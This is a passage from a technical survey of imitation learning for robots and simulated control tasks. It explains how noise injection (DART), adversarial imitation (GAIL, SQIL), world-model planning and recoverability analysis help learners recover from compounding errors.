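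If the expert always acts the same way in the same state and no noise is added, the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the learner makes any errors. Laskey and colleagues showed that adding Gaussian noise makes the KL finite. This is a weak result on its own, since the bound is still uninformative when the KL is above 2.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

The noise should match the errors of the finished learner, but the finished learner depends on data that the expert hasn't provided yet. DART approaches the answer in rounds:

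1. The expert gives some demonstrations with an initial amount of noise, which can be zero.
2. The learner trains on all the demonstrations so far.
3. A computer calculates what the learner would have done in the recorded states and compares this with what the expert chose.
4. The computer fits the noise to these errors and scales it to a target size.
5. The expert gives more demonstrations with the new noise, and the process returns to step 2.

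After a set number of rounds, the final policy is trained on all the collected data. Step 3 uses the learner's predictions, but the machine never carries them out.

For Gaussian noise, step 4 has an exact solution. A *covariance matrix* describes the noise. Each diagonal entry is the variance of the noise on one control, and each other entry measures how the noise on two controls varies together. If e is the column vector of differences between the learner's action and the expert's in one state, the best-fitting matrix Σ̂ is the average of e eᵀ over the recorded states, so each diagonal entry is the learner's mean squared error on one control.

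This estimate is often too small, because the learner tends to make larger errors in its own states than in the expert's. DART therefore scales the noise to a target α, which is a guess at the total squared error the finished learner will make over a run:

Σ = α Σ̂ / (T × tr Σ̂),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Suppose a learner's errors on a robot's two controls are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 0.04 and 0.01, so Σ̂ = diag(0.04, 0.01). The trace is 0.05, so over T = 100 steps, noise of this size adds up to an expected squared error of 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the target is 10, the matrix is doubled to diag(0.08, 0.02). The control that the learner copies less accurately still gets four times the variance of the other.

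The calculation doesn't capture whether the learner's errors favor one direction. A learner that always steers 0.2 too far right has a mean squared error of 0.04, and so does one that errs by 0.2 to the right and left equally often. DART gives both the same noise, which averages zero, although a constant error carries a van much farther off course. The slowly changing noise in the driving work is closer to a constant error.

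### Simulated walkers and a mustard bottle

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated bodies that had to move forward without falling: Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid. The experts were neural networks trained to walk by reinforcement learning. Each round added one demonstration, from which the learner received only 50 state-action pairs. Training ran for 20 rounds, or 200 for Humanoid, which has 17 controls.

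DART matched DAgger's performance on all four bodies, while behaviour cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. DART and DAgger differed most during data collection. On Humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned over 80% less than the expert. The team used this reward only to measure performance, not to train any learner.

DART also needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time on Humanoid, because DAgger retrained the learner after every demonstration, while DART retrained only after the first 50 demonstrations and then after every 25. On the same schedule, DAgger ran faster but performed much worse on Humanoid. DAgger needs an up-to-date learner to visit the right states, and DART depends less on one.

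Laskey and colleagues also tried *isotropic* noise, which has the same variance on every control and no correlations between controls. It worked badly, which they took as evidence that noise needs to be optimized. It may have failed because there was too much of it. They had set the variance to 1 on every control, for a total of 3 on Hopper and 17 on Humanoid. In a separate test, they gave the noise a random covariance matrix and varied its total variance. At a total of 0.5, random matrices did about as well as DART, while much larger or smaller totals could make the learner's losses far higher. DART's main benefit in these tests was probably finding a suitable amount of noise.

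The second experiment used human experts. Using images from its own camera, a Toyota robot had to push food boxes and bottles aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Four people with experience in robotics each gave 10 demonstrations without noise. They then each gave, in varying order, 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise scaled to three times the learner's measured error, and noise scaled to six times that error. Each policy was trained on 40 demonstrations and tested on 20 arrangements. A person who didn't know which policy was running confirmed when the path was clear.

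Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time on average. DART succeeded 79% of the time with the smaller noise, which the team reports as a 62% improvement, and 72% of the time with the larger noise. With only four demonstrators, the difference between the two noise levels could be chance, but the advantage over cloning is large. The experiment did not include DAgger, so it doesn't show whether DART or DAgger works better with people.

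Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that noise doesn't help if the learner can represent the expert's policy perfectly and has enough data, though they expect this to be rare in practice. They also assume that noise doesn't change how the expert acts. But a person who feels the controls slipping may become more cautious or overcorrect, and they suggest that the larger noise may have been too much for their demonstrators. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, add that demonstrating against noise is laborious and has to be repeated to tune α.

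### Experts with more than one good action

DART's calculation also assumes that the expert has a single right action in each state. Suppose the expert has to sweep two boxes off a table, one on the left and one on the right, and can start with either. A learner that predicts one action will average the demonstrations and move between the boxes, reaching neither. Its prediction then differs from the expert's action whichever box the expert chooses, so DART treats the expert's free choice as a large error and adds too much noise.

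Sasaki and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Disturbance Injection*, replaced the single prediction with a mixture of up to five, each for a different way of acting. Their method estimates the mixture and the noise together. It finds how many ways of acting the data support, assigns each recorded action to one of them, and measures the error within that group. When the expert chooses the left box, the method no longer counts that choice as an error in predicting the right one.

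In a simulated version of the task, the mixture trained with noise cleared 92% as many boxes as the expert, compared with 58% for the same kind of mixture trained without noise. Learners that predicted a single action scored about zero, with or without noise. The team then had a person demonstrate the task on a physical robot arm 10 times and ran 100 tests of each learner:

| Learner | Without noise | With noise |
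|---|---|---|
| Single action | 7% | 18% |
| Mixture of actions | 51% | 91% |

Noise helped little when the learner couldn't represent the expert's behavior. *Disturbance Injection under Partial Automation* (2023) later applied disturbance injection to longer robot tasks with some automated parts.

Oh and colleagues discarded any demonstration that failed to clear the table and had the expert repeat it. The learner therefore copied actions only from successful runs, which gave those actions a mild form of credit for their later consequences, even though the learner never received a score.

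### Why plain noise can be enough

DART and its Bayesian successor both adjust the noise to the learner. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this adjustment isn't always necessary. They studied continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces rather than choices from a list. Demonstrations without added noise can be especially inadequate there, because errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

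Their method collects data once. Half the runs are undisturbed, and in the other half the computer adds isotropic noise of size up to σ to the expert's actions while recording the intended ones. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The environment and the expert are deterministic and respond smoothly to changes in the state, without sudden jumps.
- The learner's policy is smooth in the same way.
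- When the expert is in control, the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially. If it shrinks by 20% at each step, for instance, about 11% remains after ten steps.

The last assumption is that the expert can recover. This assumption plays a similar role to a small recoverability constant in DAgger's bound. The environment itself can be unstable, as with a walking robot that would fall without control.

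To measure performance, Zhang and colleagues start the learner and the expert from the same state and add up the squared differences between their states and actions, counting at most 1 per step. Their theorem says that, if σ is below a limit set by the smoothness of the system,

deviation from the expert's run ≤ C × (T / σ²) × imitation error on the mixed demonstrations,

where C depends on the system but not on T. The imitation error is also a total over T steps, so with a constant error per step the bound grows with T². That is still far slower than exponential growth. Under further statistical conditions and with enough data, the factor of T disappears.

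The theorem holds because the learner's mistakes and the noise both enter the system through the controls. If a small error in one control quickly throws the robot off balance, a little noise in that control does too, so the expert demonstrates many recoveries from that kind of imbalance. Noise produces few examples of other deviations, but those deviations either rarely arise from the learner's errors or soon die away. Isotropic noise therefore puts most of the examples where errors grow fastest, without requiring anyone to measure the learner's errors.

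The undisturbed runs are necessary too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an expert that moves to a target in one step and stays there. In a system with many controls, noise almost always knocks the expert some distance away, so disturbed runs hardly ever show what to do at the target. A learner could copy all of them perfectly and still move off the target when there is no noise, a mistake that a single undisturbed run would reveal.

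Zhang and colleagues tested the method on newer versions of Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, training five learners for each setting and evaluating them on 100 runs. DAgger and DART received the same number of demonstrations, divided into five rounds. On Half-Cheetah, plain noise did about as well as both when there was enough of it. On Humanoid, it was more reliable. The researchers attribute this to poor early policies in DAgger and overly aggressive shaping of the noise in DART.

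The DART experiments, in which isotropic noise failed, used far more noise, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. The total variance on Humanoid was 17 in the DART experiments and at most 0.0625 here. Even at 0.0625, the expert fell often enough to cut the recorded steps to about 80% of the maximum.

*SCDP* (Carroll, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that moderate noise on the expert's actions can greatly help a simulated humanoid stay upright when shoved. The robot walked at 0.5 metres per second while random shoves changed its speed by up to the same amount. A learner trained on undisturbed demonstrations stayed up in 24.7% of trials. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 to the expert's actions raised this to 98.0%, although the demonstrations still contained no shoves. Shoving the expert during data collection, without action noise, worked equally well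 (98.2%). Too much noise made the robot worse at balancing while standing still.

The experts in all these walking experiments were trained by reinforcement learning, so their recoveries, and therefore the learner's, came indirectly from a task reward. The people who cleared the cupboard and swept the table had no such training for the task, but they still made useful corrections when noise was injected.

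Zhang and colleagues note that some controllers violate the smoothness assumption, and that isotropic noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. They also leave open how much more repeated interaction with the expert would help.

### Recoveries calculated from old demonstrations

Two methods from 2026 avoid disturbing the expert. Wang and Kantor estimate the learner's errors from recordings and simulation, then shift the recorded positions of a robot arm by a similar amount. They calculate a smooth path from each shifted position back to the expert's, much as Pomerleau used a formula to calculate the recovery for his synthetic images.

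They tested this in a simulation of a three-jointed arm reaching for a goal among obstacles. The expert, a planning program, took over when the learner was about to fail. Adding calculated recoveries to the data from these takeovers raised success by an average of 2.8 percentage points over five rounds. The best noise was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step in the first round, but only 2 to 4 times by the fourth. This supports DART's premise that noise should shrink as the learner improves. However, a constant noise level of 4 times the typical movement did about as well as the calculated level, so the main advantage of calculating it was not having to search for a good constant.

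In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) train a learner to predict a sequence of future positions for a robot arm. During training, they slightly alter the arm's reported position and require only the later part of the predicted sequence to match the demonstration. The earlier part can take any route there, so they don't calculate a path back. This improved average success across 51 simulated manipulation tasks.

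Both methods assume that recovery means returning to the demonstrated path, which is reasonable when an arm is a few centimetres out of place. But if the robot has knocked over the object it was reaching for, the old path may lead to an empty spot, and the recordings may contain no example of picking up the object when it is lying on its side. An expert demonstrating under noise would have had to deal with the fallen object.

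## Adversarial imitation: matching the expert's distribution of states and actions

Adversarial imitation can work from a fixed set of demonstrations that contains no mistakes, whereas DAgger and noise injection both need an expert who responds to mistakes. The learner practises the task while a classifier measures how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's, and training favours actions that lead to closer resemblance later in the run. The demonstrations determine which situations the learner should be in, and the learner discovers how to return to them by trial and error.

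### How often each state and action occurs

Behaviour cloning compares the learner's action with the expert's in one state at a time. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead compared how often the learner and the expert reach each state and take each action there. A policy's *occupancy measure*, ρ, records these frequencies:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(the state at step t is s).

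Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight, which keeps the sum finite in a task with no fixed end. Multiplying the values of ρ by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1, so they work like shares of the policy's time.

A van that drifts to the edge of the road and stays there can still have a low imitation loss on the states its expert driver visited. But its occupancy measure is far from the driver's, and steering back would bring the two closer.

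For any cost c(s, a), a policy's expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) × c(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore perform equally well under every such cost, even one that is never specified, so a learner can try to match the expert's occupancy measure without a task reward.

An occupancy measure also determines the policy that produced it. The probability π(a | s) equals ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′ available in state s.

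### Why inverse reinforcement learning leads to a match

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's behaviour to find a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, by as wide a margin as possible. Running ordinary reinforcement learning on that cost then produces a policy. Many versions are slow because they repeat the reinforcement learning every time they adjust the cost.

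Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together produce a policy with the expert's occupancy measure, ρ_E. The argument takes five steps:

1. For a given cost c, the strongest rival to the expert is the policy with the lowest value of expected cost minus H. H is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. Inverse reinforcement learning picks the c that makes this lowest value as large as possible compared with the expert's own cost.
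2. Each policy corresponds to one occupancy measure, so the rival can be described by its ρ. The quantity at stake is then −H(ρ) + Σ c(s, a) [ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)]. The choice of c maximizes it, and the choice of ρ minimizes it.
3. Suppose that c were chosen after ρ. If the rival visited some pair more often than the expert, a huge positive cost on that pair would make the total arbitrarily large. If the rival visited a pair less often, a huge negative cost would do the same. Only ρ = ρ_E keeps the total finite.
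4. The order of the two choices makes no difference. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also possible, and −H is strictly convex. Under these conditions the solution is the same in either order, and only one ρ attains it.
5. Reinforcement learning on the cost from step 1 therefore ends at ρ_E, and so at the expert's policy.

The proof allows any cost function and assumes the expert's exact frequencies are known. In practice there are only a few demonstrations. In a large environment they omit nearly all state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid the learner from visiting any of the omitted ones. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the exact match with a penalty that grows smoothly with the mismatch. Their penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Apart from a constant,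 it equals the score of the best possible classifier for telling the two distributions apart, so training such a classifier gives an estimate of the divergence.

### The training loop

The resulting method, GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), repeats four steps:

1. The learner runs the task with its current policy, and a computer records its pairs of state and action.
2. A neural network, the *discriminator*, trains to tell these pairs from the expert's. Its output D(s, a) is between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner.
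3. Each of the learner's pairs receives a cost of log D(s, a). This is 0 when D is 1 and becomes more negative as D falls, so the lowest costs go to the pairs that look most like the expert's.
4. For each pair, the computer adds up the discounted costs from that step to the end of the run. It then changes the policy slightly, to make actions followed by low totals more probable. A limit on the size of the change keeps noisy estimates from wrecking the policy.

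The discriminator has to keep training because the policy keeps changing. Adversarial imitation takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another trains to distinguish them from real ones.

Unlike DAgger and noise injection, step 4 credits actions for their later consequences, so the learner is maximizing a reward, though not a task reward. The total covers the rest of the run, so drifting away from the expert's states and staying away lowers it. This is how these methods can avoid the compounding errors of cloning.

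### A track with two states

A small example shows how the costs favour recovery. Suppose there are only two states, on the track and off it, and ignore the actions. The expert is always on the track, and the learner is on it half the time.

Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation learning, give a formula for the best possible discriminator. With D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, it is

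D = ρ(learner) / [ρ(learner) + ρ(expert)].

On the track, D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3, so the cost is log(1/3), or about −1.10. Off the track, D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1, so the cost is 0.

Suppose the learner is off the track and needs three steps to get back. Over the next ten steps, ignoring discounting, returning gives a total cost of about 7 × (−1.10) = −7.7, while staying off the track gives 0. Training therefore makes the actions that led back to the track more likely. No demonstration shows how to get back, so the learner has to come across those actions while practising.

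As the learner improves, the costs change:

| Learner's time on the track | Cost on the track | Cost off the track |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.10 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.75 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.69 | not determined |

When the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 wherever they go, so every state they visit has the same cost. In states that neither visits, the formula for D becomes 0 divided by 0, and the discriminator could output any value. The formula that recovers a policy from its occupancy measure is also undefined in states the policy never visits, because it divides by the state's total occupancy, which is zero.

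Matching therefore teaches the learner to recover only from the states its own errors lead it to during training. A learner can also match the expert by making no errors. If something pushes it away from the expert's states after training, it may still recover, using what it learned from earlier errors, but matching doesn't guarantee this. In practice, GAIL's policies act partly at random during training, so they keep making small errors and getting some practice at recovering from them.

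### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost function, then hid that function from the learners. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. Learners received 4 to 25 demonstrations on most of the tasks with simulated bodies, but 80 to 240 on Humanoid.

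Some of the average scores show how large the differences were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

On a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%, GAIL scored at least 70% with almost every number of demonstrations tested. On Humanoid, it matched the expert even with the fewest demonstrations, while behavioral cloning scored below 60% with the most.

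Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than random actions, which average −43.2. Adding a small entropy bonus raised its score to −32.4, still well below cloning. With 11 demonstrations, the two methods were about level. Small errors probably compound less on Reacher than on the walking tasks because the arm can't fall over, so GAIL has less to improve on.

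The walking results depend partly on how Ho and Ermon prepared the data. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that Ho and Ermon kept only every 20th step of the expert's runs to make imitation harder. It reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when learners receive the full runs. The tests also began from each task's normal starting positions, so a high score could come from making fewer mistakes, recovering from them, or both.

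GAIL needs few demonstrations but a great deal of practice. Four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, while the learner generated 25 million on tasks such as Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to the practice the experts needed to learn from the true cost. They attribute the amount partly to GAIL's need to find corrections by trying random actions and seeing which bring its occupancy measure closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can ask the expert for corrections. They expected the most efficient method to combine a model of the environment with access to the expert.

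That much practice is unrealistic on most physical robots, and the learner makes its mistakes on the real machine. Kostrikov and colleagues reduced the amount of practice needed by a factor of about ten on average. GAIL uses each batch of experience for one policy update and then discards it, but their method stores all of it and trains on it repeatedly. As a result, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of the learner's past policies instead of its current one. In theory this requires a correction, but the method worked well without one.

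### When the sign of the reward carries knowledge of the task

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that GAIL's reward can favour long or short episodes regardless of what the demonstrations contain. A cost of log D is the same as a reward of −log D, which is never negative. The learner receives no more reward once an episode ends, so it gains by prolonging the episode. On a walking task where a fall ends the episode, this rewards staying upright.

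To test the bonus alone, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair. The learner then received a reward of about 0.69 at every step and no information from the demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than cloning.

The same bonus does harm when the aim is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, where the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner that goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal has taken one useless loop. Against this learner, the best discriminator gives the following rewards:

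- Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of each party's moves, so D = 1/2 and the reward is 0.69.
- Moving from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 1/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- Moving from 2 back to 1 never occurs in the demonstrations, so D = 1 and the reward is 0.

With γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route earns about 1.78 in total and the loop earns about 2.44. The learner can collect the reward for the first move twice, and nothing penalizes it for going back.

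Kostrikov and colleagues saw this kind of failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. The learner failed completely with the reward that is never negative, even though it had 600 human demonstrations.

Changing the sign doesn't solve the problem. The alternative reward log(1 − D) is never positive, so the learner gains by ending the episode early, even by falling over. A third reward, log(1 − D) − log D, can be positive or negative. But early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the learner may again end episodes early.

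These biases arise because the methods give a reward of zero for everything after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator learn this reward too. They treated the end of an episode as a move into an extra state that the learner never leaves, and included that state in the data for both the learner and the expert. If the expert usually finishes early, the extra state is common in the expert's data, and reaching it earns a high reward. With this change, the learner quickly learned the robot arm tasks from the same kind of demonstrations.

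A designer who picks the sign that suits a task therefore supplies some knowledge of the task, even though the learner never receives a task reward. The survival bonus probably explains part of GAIL's success on Hopper, but it can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where episodes always have the same length.

### Fixed rewards instead of a discriminator

*SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) removes the discriminator. It gives every step in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every step the learner takes a reward of 0, even if the learner does exactly what the expert would have done.

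The learner trains by *Q-learning*, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The value is the expected total discounted reward if the learner takes that action and then follows its current policy. Training moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so value spreads backwards from the demonstrated states to states from which the learner can reach them.

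As a simplified example, suppose a learner on the demonstrated path can expect a reward of 1 at every future step, while actions taken off the path earn no immediate reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of being on the path is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. An action that leads onto the path from just outside it has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an action that brings the learner within one step of the path has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The learner therefore tends to choose actions that lead back to the path, even though they earn nothing immediately.

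Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own experience. Without this balance, as the learner collected more zero-reward steps that resemble the expert's, the advantage of copying the expert would gradually disappear.

Reddy and colleagues tested recovery directly in a car racing game. They turned the car 90 degrees at the start, so that it faced the edge of the road. The demonstrations contained no such position, nor any in which the car was far out of line with the road. These were the average scores over 100 test episodes:

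| Method | Normal start | Turned start |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL, trained by Q-learning | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

The cloned policy tended to drive straight onto the grass. SQIL's policy made a tight turn through the grass, straightened up on the road and then drove like the expert. GAIL failed from both starts, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images. GAIL's score is therefore weak evidence about whether matching an occupancy measure can teach recovery.

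SQIL's score shows that a learner can discover a recovery that nobody demonstrated. It doesn't show that a learner can recover from a position it has never practised, because both SQIL and GAIL had practised from the turned position.

A second test used a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, this time with a starting position that never occurred in the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues removed parts of SQIL one at a time to find out which of them recovery depended on:

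| Method | Landings from the unfamiliar start |
|---|---|
| Expert | 93% |
| SQIL | 89% |
| GAIL | 67% |
| SQIL, practising with random actions | 47% |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 41% |
| SQIL without practice | 12% |
| Cloning | 7% |

Setting γ to 0 makes an action's value depend only on its immediate reward, not on later consequences. This more than halved the success rate from the unfamiliar start. From the usual start, every version succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time, so the missing parts mattered mainly for recovery. Practising with random actions was also much worse than practising with the learner's own policy, which gives experience of the states the learner gets into. All these figures are the best results over any 100 consecutive episodes during training, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

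Reddy and colleagues showed that, apart from one term involving the starting state, SQIL's training rule changes the policy in the same direction as behaviour cloning with an added penalty. The penalty pushes the learner's values to be consistent from one state to the next, which brings in information about where actions lead. They did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations.

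### Planning a way back

A learner can do some of its practice in a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, combined a world model with a reward model that works much like GAIL's discriminator. The reward model learns to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the learner's. The resulting system, SAILOR, uses both models to correct a cloned policy while it is running:

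1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions of a robot arm.
2. A planner generates 256 random changes to this proposal and predicts the result of each in the world model.
3. The reward model scores the predicted states, and another network estimates how much reward would follow after the eight steps.
4. The planner generates new changes similar to the best ones, and repeats the process for six rounds.
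5. The arm carries out the first action of the corrected plan, and the planning starts again from the new state.

SAILOR therefore searches for a recovery when one is needed, whereas GAIL and SQIL have to find recoveries beforehand and store them in the policy. SAILOR also stores some of the recoveries it finds. Periodically during training, the planner labels states from recent runs with its corrected actions, and the cloned policy trains on these labels. This is a form of DAgger in which the planner replaces the human expert.

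Jain and colleagues compared SAILOR with the cloned policy alone on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door, stacking blocks and using a tool to push a cube. Both received the same demonstrations, but SAILOR also had 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice, depending on the task. SAILOR succeeded more often on every task and with every number of demonstrations they tried. On some tasks they also gave cloning five to ten times as many demonstrations, but its performance levelled off after about 100 and remained below SAILOR's.

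They also ran a version without a world model, which trained the policy directly on the learned reward. It didn't match SAILOR even with five times as much practice. The world model reduces the practice needed because the planner can try hundreds of alternatives from one real state without carrying them out.

To examine recovery more closely, Jain and colleagues let the cloned policy run until it failed, then reset the robot to an earlier point from which it could still succeed. In the examples they report, SAILOR completed the task from there. In one example, the cloned policy had grasped a tool correctly but narrowly missed when hanging it up, and the reward model's score fell when it missed.

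A planner that searches hard enough might find actions that score well without doing the task. Jain and colleagues tested for this by giving the planner up to eight times as many alternatives as it had used in training, and performance did not fall.

### Practising mistakes that the learner can undo

World models also suffer from covariate shift, because their predictions are reliable only in states like those in their training data. One remedy is to penalize the policy for entering states where the predictions are uncertain. An earlier method, CMIL, does this by training several predictors and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But a policy that avoids uncertain states collects no data there, so the model never learns what happens just after a mistake.

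Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Conservatism* that a world model's average error on the states of normal operation limits its error during recovery only if normal operation covers the recovery states well enough. Their method, RECON, adds a second policy, the explorer, to collect the missing data. The main policy still avoids uncertainty and is the only one used after training.

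The explorer earns extra reward for reaching states that are both uncertain and recoverable. To estimate recoverability, the algorithm simulates the main policy in the world model for five steps from a given state. The state counts as recoverable if, towards the end of those steps, the discriminator scores the main policy's behaviour about as highly as usual. This estimate depends on what the learner can currently repair, unlike the recoverability constant in DAgger's bound, which depends on what the expert could repair.

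In a 500-step run, the explorer takes over for 15 bursts of 10 steps, and the main policy controls the rest. The main policy often has to continue from wherever a burst ends, so the data include its attempts to recover.

Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL on eight simulated tasks, with the same demonstrations and the same amount of practice. They then tested the main policies under disturbances that had not occurred in training. Success rates on five of the tasks, with CMIL's first and RECON's second, were as follows:

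| Task | Normal conditions | Delayed actions | Jolts and changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 41% → 100% | 30% → 100% | 16% → 47% |
| Closing a tap | 30% → 70% | 5% → 85% | 16% → 66% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% → 70% | 80% → 80% | 78% → 86% |
| Opening a drawer | 100% → 100% | 95% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Hammering | 0% → 2.5% | 8% → 26% | 10% → 4% |

The gains on the maze and the tap are large, while the results on the other three tasks are mixed. Each figure averages only three training runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. In the maze, CMIL's learner tended to enter one turn too fast and hit the wall. RECON's explorer had gathered more data from positions just off the expert's path there, and its learner spent less time along the wall.

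An explorer rewarded only for uncertainty did about as well early in training as one that also used the recoverability estimate, but it did worse later, most clearly in the maze and on a task with a walking robot. It also used practice time on unfamiliar states from which the main policy could not recover.

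## When mistakes can be repaired, and when interaction is needed

A learner can learn to recover from mistakes, by asking an expert or by practising, only if those mistakes can be undone. A learner that rarely makes mistakes may have little need to learn this. These two limits determine how much a learner gains from interaction, meaning training in which it acts for itself, with or without an expert to consult.

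### A loop and a cliff

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small decision problems to distinguish mistakes that can be undone from those that can't. In LOOP, borrowed from Ross and colleagues, the aim is to spend time in state s₁. The expert always moves towards s₁, so its demonstrations never include s₂, a state that a learner can enter by mistake. The right action in s₂ leads back to s₁, but a learner that keeps choosing wrongly can stay in s₂ for the rest of the run. In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the learner into a state it can never leave.

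Suppose a run lasts T = 100 steps, each step in the wrong state adds 1 to the total loss, and the learner has a 0.001 chance of choosing wrongly at each step in the right state.

A cloned policy has no data on s₂ in LOOP, so its behaviour there depends on luck. If it chooses the action that leads back, each slip wastes one step and the expected cost of a run is about 0.1. If it stays, a slip wastes the rest of the run and the expected cost is about 4.8. More demonstrations may make slips rarer, but they can't provide data on how to return from s₂.

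With DAgger, recovery no longer depends on luck. When an early policy enters s₂ by mistake, the expert labels that state with the action that leads back, and the expected cost falls to about 0.1. Adversarial imitation can reach the same result without asking the expert for labels, because the learner can find the way out of s₂ by interacting with the environment.

In CLIFF, neither method can teach the learner to recover, because no action leads out of the state at the bottom, even if the expert labels that state or the learner practices. If the learner can fall at any step, an error rate of 0.001 gives an expected cost of about 4.8 with either method.

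Training can still make falls rarer, but the methods differ in how heavily they penalize a fall. Cloning and DAgger both count it as one wrong action, and the labels DAgger collects during the rest of the run are useless. Adversarial imitation also penalizes every later step at the bottom, because those steps look unlike the expert's. A fall on the first step therefore incurs about 100 steps of penalties, which is a strong training signal against falling.

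But when mistakes are permanent, no method can rule out a total cost that grows in proportion to T². Swamy and colleagues proved that this can happen with a fixed error rate in a single state, even if the learner never errs anywhere else. To keep the average cost at 0.01 per step in the example above, the learner needs an error rate of about 0.0002 for runs of 100 steps and 0.00002 for runs of 1,000.

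### Defining recoverability

The recoverability constant u, which appeared in DAgger's bound, captures the difference between the two problems. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert control the rest of the run. Then

u = the largest value of Q(s, a) − Q(s, the expert's action), over all states s and actions a.

In LOOP, the expert spends one step in s₂ after a wrong action before returning to s₁, so u = 1. In CLIFF, even the expert can't climb out after a wrong action, so u is about T.

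Swamy and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the limit must hold for every cost function the task might have, because the learner doesn't know the true one. Recoverability then depends on the possible cost functions as well as on the expert. Suppose a robot arm knocks over a cup of coffee and returns to its path a second later. If only the arm's position matters, u is small, but if the state of the table matters too, the damage may last for the rest of the run.

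They also give a simple condition that guarantees recovery within k steps. It holds when the states after k steps have the same probabilities whether the expert picks all k actions or someone else picks the first and the expert picks the remaining k − 1. By then, the effect of the first action has disappeared.

### Three ways to match an expert

Adversarial imitation does not need the true cost because it matches the expert under many possible costs at once. Swamy and colleagues generalize this to a game in which a discriminator searches for the function that best separates the learner from the expert. They sort methods into three families by what the discriminator may compare.

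The first family compares the immediate rewards or costs that the learner and the expert each collect on their own runs. The other two compare *action values*, such as the Q defined above. They differ in whose states they use and in who they assume is in control after the action.

| What the method matches | What it needs | Examples | Worst-case extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on the learner's runs | Practice | GAIL | order εT |
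| Action values, on the expert's states | Demonstrations only | Behaviour cloning | order εT² |
| The expert's action values, on the learner's states | Practice and an expert who answers | DAgger | order εuT |

Matching values can be better than matching actions when the expert has several good options. In a toy simulation of a drone in a forest, the expert passed trees on either side. DAgger averaged the left and right turns, so the drone flew into the first tree. A variant that could compare how well the drone avoided trees, regardless of direction, got through the forest.

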